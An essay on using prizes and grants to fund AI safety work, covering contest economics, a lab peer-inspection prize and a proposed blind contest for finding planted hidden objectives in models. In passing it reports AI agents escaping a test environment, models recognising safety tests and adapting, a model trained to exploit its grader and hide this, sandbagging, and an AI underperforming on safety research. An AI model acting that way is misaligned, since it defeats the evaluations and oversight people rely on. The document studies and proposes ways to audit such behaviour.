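A single grant can be larger than the total these programmes have paid. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offered up to $1 million per project for research on the risks from large numbers of interacting AI agents. In the UK-led Alignment Project, which also funds research through grants, four Canadian teams will each receive $165,000 for a year, along with computing power and expert support (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Labs fund grants too. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million from leading AI developers and philanthropists, which chose its latest projects from over 100 proposals.

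The simplest reason to prefer grants is that researchers need money before they do the work. The ELK contest paid an average of about $1,400 per proposal, and the Inverse Scaling Prize and the AI Alignment Awards paid about $560 per entry. One person who didn't enter the AI Alignment Prize had expected to need about a month to produce something that could win. Few people can take a month off for that average return unless they already have a salary or a grant, and prizes don't cover computing costs during the work. A much larger purse would help, but Slepnev expected it to attract mostly bad entries.

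Sponsors also struggle to write the performance standard that an inducement prize needs, and nobody can yet write one for most of alignment theory. The organisers who tried ended up judging how promising entries were, as a grant panel does. Grants have a further advantage in a small field, because funders are likely to remember who used their last grant well.

Prizes can still find people whom a grant panel would overlook, and they require no paperwork from applicants. Prizes and grants can also work together. Harms expects grants to get projects started and prizes to reward the ones that succeed. Cambridge Digital Minds, a University of Cambridge group, is combining the two in its *Inter-AI Morality Prize*, a contest on how AI systems treat one another. The contest closes in May 2027 and offers a first prize of $20,000 and follow-on funding, so a newcomer who wins may be able to keep working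 on the subject.

A bill before the US Congress, the *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Cory Booker, 2026), would have the National Science Foundation run contests with prizes of at least $1 million, and at least $10 million for a breakthrough in detecting or treating cancer. Even the smallest prize would exceed the $780,000 that the six safety programmes have paid in total. Most of the contest subjects are uses of AI in fields such as health, energy and materials, but some are problems with AI systems themselves: reducing bias, tracing where content came from, and explaining how a system reaches its answers.

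The foundation would have to set out a problem statement, a target and a way of checking results for each contest. That should be easier for tracing content than for corrigibility, so the bill may favour the parts of AI safety that are already easiest to measure. The sponsors' summary mentions no appropriation for the prizes. According to the summary, the bill would let the foundation accept money from companies and other donors as long as donations did not affect the choice of winners, so a frontier lab could fund a contest and also enter it.

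## Could a prize draw frontier labs toward safety?

The safety prizes so far went mostly to individuals and small teams, but a few companies train the most capable models and decide when to release them. A prize that changed how those companies behave might do more than one that brought in another hundred essays. The argument for offering one needs four premises:

1. Frontier labs will work for recognition when the subject is safety.
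2. A sponsor can state a safety goal, and an adjudicator can tell who has met it.
3. A lab cannot win without doing real safety work.
4. The lab would not have done that work anyway.

If labs want the recognition but nobody can judge whether they have met the goal, the prize will probably lead to a quarrel like Harrison's. If the labs would have done the work anyway, the sponsor is only buying them publicity.

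### Whether labs want a reputation for safety

The race for famous theorems showed that labs will spend millions of dollars on recognition that helps sell their models. Safety helps sales less reliably. A bank may pay more for a model that won't leak its customers' data, but few buyers will pay to reduce the chance that a model escapes before release, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

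Labs do respond to public concern, though. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded the same week by promising outside evaluators desks and access badges at the company's offices, and the right to publish key findings without Anthropic's editorial control (Ough, 2026, *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*). Within hours, his competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support.

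This suggests that all three men care how their companies look on safety. But Ough also points out that the plan might keep legislators away, and wanting to avoid regulation would not make labs compete. A company that fears regulation needs the whole industry to look responsible, and gains little from looking better than its rivals.

Labs also get much of their credit when they make a promise. OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team in 2023 and dissolved it within a year. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) notes that both companies were calling for outside checks while developing their own private oversight systems. A prize could improve on this by recognizing only results.

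A sponsor may not need the labs to enter. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, attacked the safeguards of four frontier models under identical conditions and announced the resulting ranking in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks, while FAR.AI broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. It also published a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that other developers already use, so a lab with a poor result can hardly claim that the standard is unachievable.

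This kind of ranking puts pressure on the labs that would stay out of a voluntary contest. It is also a cheap way to test whether labs want this recognition. If FAR.AI repeats the attacks every few months, it can see whether the two labs that did badly improve faster than they had before the ranking. Improvement after one ranking would not prove much, since labs update their safeguards anyway.

### How much a win would have to be worth

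In the contest formula, each of four equal entrants spends 3/16 of what a win is worth. For each lab to spend $50 million, a win must be worth 50 × 16/3, or about $267 million. If the purse is $20 million, recognition must be worth the other $247 million.

| Spending by each lab | What a win must be worth | Recognition needed on top of a $20 million purse |
|---|---|---|
| $3.75 million | $20 million | None |
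| $10 million | $53 million | $33 million |
| $50 million | $267 million | $247 million |
| $100 million | $533 million | $513 million |

Recognition could be worth $247 million to a very large company. If a lab had yearly sales of $50 billion and kept 30 cents of each extra dollar as profit, a win would have to raise one year's sales by about 1.6% to be worth that much. A widely reported safety ranking might do that if large customers consulted it when choosing a supplier. An award known only to safety researchers almost certainly would not, although it might help with recruiting.

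The purse matters little at this scale. Doubling it to $40 million would raise each lab's spending by $3.75 million, the same increase as making the recognition 8% more valuable. The sponsor would probably do more good by spending the extra $20 million on credible judging and on making sure buyers see the results.

Suppose instead that only two of the labs value a win at $267 million and the others care only about the purse. Those two would spend about $67 million each, and the others would spend nothing, because the two would already be spending far more than the purse. Total spending would fall from $200 million to $133 million, and all of it would come from the labs that care most about a reputation for safety. The prize would not influence the least careful lab, which may be the one that most needs to change.

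### Work the labs would have done anyway

Even $50 million of spending per lab could overstate what a prize achieves. If each lab already spends $40 million on work that would count toward the contest, the prize adds only $10 million per lab in the simple model. A lab that already spends more than $50 million has no reason to add anything.

*Proposal for an AI safety prize* tries to deal with this through eligibility rules that would exclude ideas made public before the contest opened and ideas that sponsoring companies had already developed in private. A judge can check when an idea was published, but cannot easily find out what was in a company's internal documents. Delaney, who favours prizes in *AI safety prizes*, accepts that a prize will not necessarily cause the winning work.

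A prize that excludes old ideas may also reject some of the most useful work. If a lab adopts a defence its competitors have used for a year, its users become safer even though the lab has invented nothing. It therefore seems better to judge frontier labs on how their practices change than on how new their ideas are. The sponsor could score every lab before announcing the prize, then reward improvement on that score. It would have to keep the plan secret until then, because a lab that knew about it would have a reason to get a low first score.

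### Why safety is hard to score

A prize needs a target that entrants know in advance and an outsider can check. The score should rise if and only if a model becomes safer. Serious harm is a poor target because it is rare. To be 95% confident that a model causes an accident in fewer than one task in a million, an adjudicator would have to watch about three million tasks without seeing an accident, since (1 − 1/1,000,000)^3,000,000 is about 5%. Those tasks would also have to resemble what people will ask of the model later.

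A model can easily avoid accidents by refusing every request, so a contest must also measure usefulness. DARPA showed how a contest can do this when it scored repaired software by multiplying security by availability.

General ability can also distort the score. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined each model's results on ordinary ability tests into one capability score, for dozens of language models, and checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, including a well-known test of truthfulness. Measures of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) correlated much less. On a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, more capable models looked less safe because they knew more.

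If a contest used a safety benchmark on which more capable models tend to score higher, the lab with the most capable model could win without doing any safety work. An organiser can partly correct for this by estimating the usual safety score for a model of a given capability and crediting only the points above it. Suppose the usual safety score is 65 for a model with a capability score of 60, and 80 for a model with a capability score of 80. If the weaker model scores 75 on safety and the stronger one 82, the weaker one wins by 10 points to 2. But the organiser would need results from many models to estimate the usual score, and there are only a few at the frontier.

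FAR.AI's results support the finding on jailbreaks. They show a hundredfold gap in resistance to attack among four frontier models, much larger than differences in general ability could plausibly explain, so resistance seems to depend on work that only some labs do.

Test detection is probably the worst problem. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test can score highly and still be dangerous in use. In a 2025 study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. Shown one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. More recently, OpenAI has said that newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*.

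A prize could make this worse even if every lab is honest. Suppose a lab trains 20 versions of a model and enters the one with the best score on practice tests. Some versions may score well because they are better at recognizing when they are being tested, so the lab will tend to choose them without meaning to.

Delaney considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment, payable only if a varied panel of safety researchers agrees that someone has solved it. The panel would have to rule out every failure that its members had not yet seen. He also suggests a series of prizes judged in hindsight. For each year covered, a jury would award $10 million annually over the following ten years to whoever it judged had done most to make the original year go well. Covering ten years would take 100 awards and $1 billion. The sponsor would not have to write a standard beforehand, but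 entrants would have to guess what a jury would value up to ten years later.

Narrower goals look more promising. An organiser can measure how hard it is to get past a model's safeguards, or whether a monitor catches an AI agent that researchers have told to misbehave. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that philanthropists fund prizes for AI verification technology, which would let outsiders check claims about how a company trains or runs its models. Judges could test whether a device gives accurate readings, regardless of who built it. Meeting any of these goals would address only a small part of safety, but a sponsor could say what it was paying for.

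### A prize for inspecting one another

One current prize targets how labs behave. Yang (2026) reported in October for the Chinese site DoNews, in *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*, that Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) was offering between $5 million and $20 million to non-governmental bodies that get frontier labs to help inspect one another. SFC handles grants from the investor Jaan Tallinn, who will give at least $5 million. He will add one dollar for every two from other funders, up to $5 million more, so the total reaches $20 million if the others give $10 million.

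The inspections would look for dangers that arise before a model's release, such as thieves stealing it or the model getting out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where a lab tests it. Each inspection has three participants:

- The independent supervisor is a non-governmental body with experience of auditing AI. It starts and leads the inspection on behalf of the public.
- The peer assistant is another frontier lab. It works as the supervisor's contractor and supplies experts, computing power and AI systems.
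- The inspected lab agrees to the inspection in order to improve its safety and to earn trust for the improvements.

According to *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026), OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and spent days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Customers never see most of what a lab does before release, so ordinary competition gives the lab little reason to be careful at that stage.

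Purse size is less of a problem in this design because the prize goes to the auditors. In the contest formula, four equal auditors competing for a single $20 million purse would spend $3.75 million each, as four labs would. That sum would be minor for a frontier lab but could be a large part of a nonprofit's yearly budget. The auditors would have a strong reason to keep asking the labs for access, and the labs could not easily refuse in public after their chief executives had welcomed outside evaluators.

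An adjudicator can easily confirm that an inspection took place, but judging whether it was thorough is much harder. Two labs that inspect each other have reason to be lenient, since each will be inspected in turn. An independent supervisor helps only if it can direct the work and publish what it finds. SFC could have a later team search for problems the inspectors missed. Or, with the lab's consent, it could hide a few known faults in the inspected systems and count how many the inspectors find.

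Other labs may also wonder whether the sponsor is neutral, because Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. SFC already consults a panel of outside organisations on disputed grants, and a similar panel could choose the winners. About a month before Yang's report, Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators. Any inspection there would therefore be partly due to that promise rather than the prize, but the promise did not include staff from a competitor.

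### Auditing contests that already exist

A different approach is to test how well people can uncover a model's objectives. Researchers have run small contests of this kind since 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated grader that rewards models during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective, and the fourth was the only one without access to the model's internal workings and training data.

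Later in 2025, Anthropic had an AI auditing agent examine the same model. The agent identified the objective in 13% of single attempts, and in 42% when it pooled the findings of many attempts.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a less encouraging result that December, when it tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team could not reliably tell which. Training a suspect model on one correct answer brought out its full ability, but it also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so the method raised false alarms.

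*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Tools that worked well by themselves often did little to help an AI investigator that had to decide how to use them. How hard an audit was also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

### A contest modelled on CASP

Planted objectives would suit a blind contest like CASP, because the organisers know the answers in advance. It could run every year as follows:

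1. The organisers train 20 research models. They plant a concealed objective in 14, such as favouring one company's products, and make only harmless changes to the other six.
2. They write down every objective, seal the list and publish a digital fingerprint of the file, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
3. Teams get six weeks of full access to the models. For each one they submit the probability that it has a concealed objective and a short description of what the objective is.
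4. Assessors, who know the teams only by number, compare the entries with the sealed list.
5. Teams publish their methods and code, and the organisers then release the names and scores.

The probabilities can be graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the truth (1 if the model has an objective, 0 if it is clean), so lower is better. A team that gives a 90% chance to a model with an objective scores (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01. If the model turns out to be clean, the same forecast scores 0.9², or 0.81. A team that has learned nothing from investigating still knows that 14 of the 20 models have objectives, so it can forecast 70% for every model and average 0.21. A team that averages more than 0.21 would have scored better without investigating.

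Assessing the descriptions takes more judgement, and judges' standards drift. Schipper assessed eight of the 234 entries in a three-day AI safety contest in September 2026. He checked his consistency with a script and found that his standard had dropped by three quarters of a level as he went. Assessors could avoid some of this drift by using each description to predict how the model will answer 50 new questions. A vague description such as "the model is sometimes biased" would earn little because it would be of little help in predicting the answers.

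In 2026, Stanford's AI Measurement Science (AIMS) group ran a contest with several of these features, *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*. Entrants wrote code to predict whether an AI system had answered a question correctly, and the organisers scored the code on responses they had never released. The listed rewards were authorship of a joint paper and a chance to present at a workshop. The top ten teams had to publish their code to appear in the final ranking.

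#### Who would run it, and what it would cost

The organiser needs technical skill and the trust of companies that dislike each other. AISI has the skill, having already run a game of this type. Trust may be harder to find. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work. One option is for a government institute to train the models and for university researchers with no stake in any lab to do the scoring.

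A rough budget for one round might be:

- six staff for a year at $250,000 each, or $1.5 million
- $500,000 to train the models, including failed attempts
- $800,000 of computing for 20 teams
- $400,000 for assessors, security and a conference.

The total is $3.2 million, more than twice the federal grant for a CASP round, which relies on donated work. Even so, $20 million would pay for six rounds at that price.

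Labs might well enter, since they have some of the strongest teams for this work and a good rank would help them recruit more strong researchers. Having to publish their methods might not deter them, because they may guard auditing methods less closely than methods for making models more capable. Anthropic, for example, published its 2025 study in detail.

#### How teams could game it

Teams could look for traces of the training instead of the objective. If the original model is public, a team can subtract its internal numbers from those of the altered version and study the difference. The organisers should therefore start from a private model and give the six clean models just as much extra training. Even then, teams will learn an organiser's habits after a few rounds. Asking several groups to plant the objectives, with a new group each year, would make that knowledge less useful.

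Feedback during the contest is another weakness. Entrants in the Stanford contest received a result for each submission over about three months. Such feedback helps entrants improve, but it also lets them tune their code to the hidden data, as Baidu's team did with ImageNet. In a contest with only 20 models, a few rounds of feedback would reveal most of the answers, so the organisers would have to withhold every score until the end.

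Many teams would also use AI agents as investigators, and those agents may not always perform as well as they can. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If many teams relied on the same model, they would share its blind spots, and the contest would overstate how well hidden an objective was. The organisers could ask every team which models it used, then compare results between models.

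#### What a good score would not prove

A high score would show that a team can find objectives planted on purpose in a research model. An objective that develops by accident in ordinary training could look quite different. *AuditBench* found that difficulty depends on the planting method, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Contest teams would also know that most of the models had something to find, while an auditor at a lab doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

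The score would measure the skill of a lab's auditors rather than the safety of its products, so a company could win and then release a model that its winning team had never examined, or ignore what the team found. A sponsor could partly address this by requiring winners to apply their method to their next model and publish the result, but some labs would then decline to enter.

### Objections and replies

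Winners will advertise their results, and customers may take first place in a safety contest to mean that a lab's products are safe. The sponsor can limit this by owning the contest's name and letting winners use it only with an approved description of what the contest tested. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by firms they select. Even a narrow score from an outsider would improve on that low standard, provided nobody exaggerates what it shows.

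Safety research can also make models more capable or more dangerous. A method that shows what a model is doing internally may help a lab train the next one faster. The planting methods are a more direct worry, because a way to plant an objective that 20 expert teams could not find would interest anyone who wanted to sabotage a model. The organisers could publish how teams detected objectives and share the planting methods only with vetted researchers. Outsiders would then find it harder to check the contest, and some would object.

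A deadline gives teams a reason to keep useful results to themselves. In CASP the delay does little harm to biology, but a lab that discovers in March how to catch a deceptive model should not wait for a conference in December to share the method. Rounds of a few months would shorten the delay. The rules could also give full credit to a team that published early, even if others then used its method.

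The limited number of experienced safety researchers seems a harder objection to answer. If a researcher costs a lab $1 million a year, including computing, $50 million pays for 50 researchers for a year. A lab might hire some of them, but it would probably take others from problems that no contest measures. In *Oh Laude-y!*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes similar complaints about a US funding competition in which eight teams receive $250,000 each and spend six months competing for $10 million. He thinks its list of topics favours what industry wants. He also points out that when 300 people each spend a day applying for a one-year fellowship, they may use more research time than it pays for.

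Rotating the subject each year would help with this, and grants could fund work on problems that nobody can score. A sponsor might also reserve part of the prize money for whoever best shows that the contest missed something important.

Competition law limits what labs can agree with each other. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and an agreement to delay new models could count as a restraint even if its purpose was safety. An ordinary contest carries little of this risk, because each lab decides for itself whether to enter and how hard to try. The sponsor should write the rules itself and avoid any condition about release dates.

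SFC's inspections need more care, since a competitor's staff might see product plans or prices. The supervisor could act as an intermediary between the two labs and pass on only information relevant to safety. Technical methods may eventually reduce how much anyone has to see. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Topics included zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

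### Regulation and purchase commitments

A law can bind a lab that ignores a prize. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the act will affect AI governance elsewhere. According to an opinion article in Fortune (2026), a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further by licensing independent organisations to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds.

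Regulators face the same measurement problem as prize sponsors. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework that would make developers submit models to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so the centre's staff and tools would limit what the requirement could achieve. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* adds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Contests could supply some of those methods. AVERI, a nonprofit described in Kahn's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), wants outsiders to audit the labs. Its auditors would need to know which techniques find problems.

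Purchase commitments increase sales directly. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, payable only for vaccines that met a set standard. Governments or large companies could similarly promise contracts to any lab whose models passed a safety test. If a lab kept 30 cents of each dollar as profit, it would need contracts worth about $890 million to gain as much as from the $267 million win. That is far more than any safety prize has offered, but the buyers would get AI services they may have wanted anyway.

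Every lab that passed the test could share in the sales, so even a lab with no hope of coming first would have a reason to improve. But labs would have no reason to do better than the test required, whereas a ranking rewards the leader for going further. Buyers would still need a test that a lab could not pass just because its model was more capable or could detect that it was being tested.
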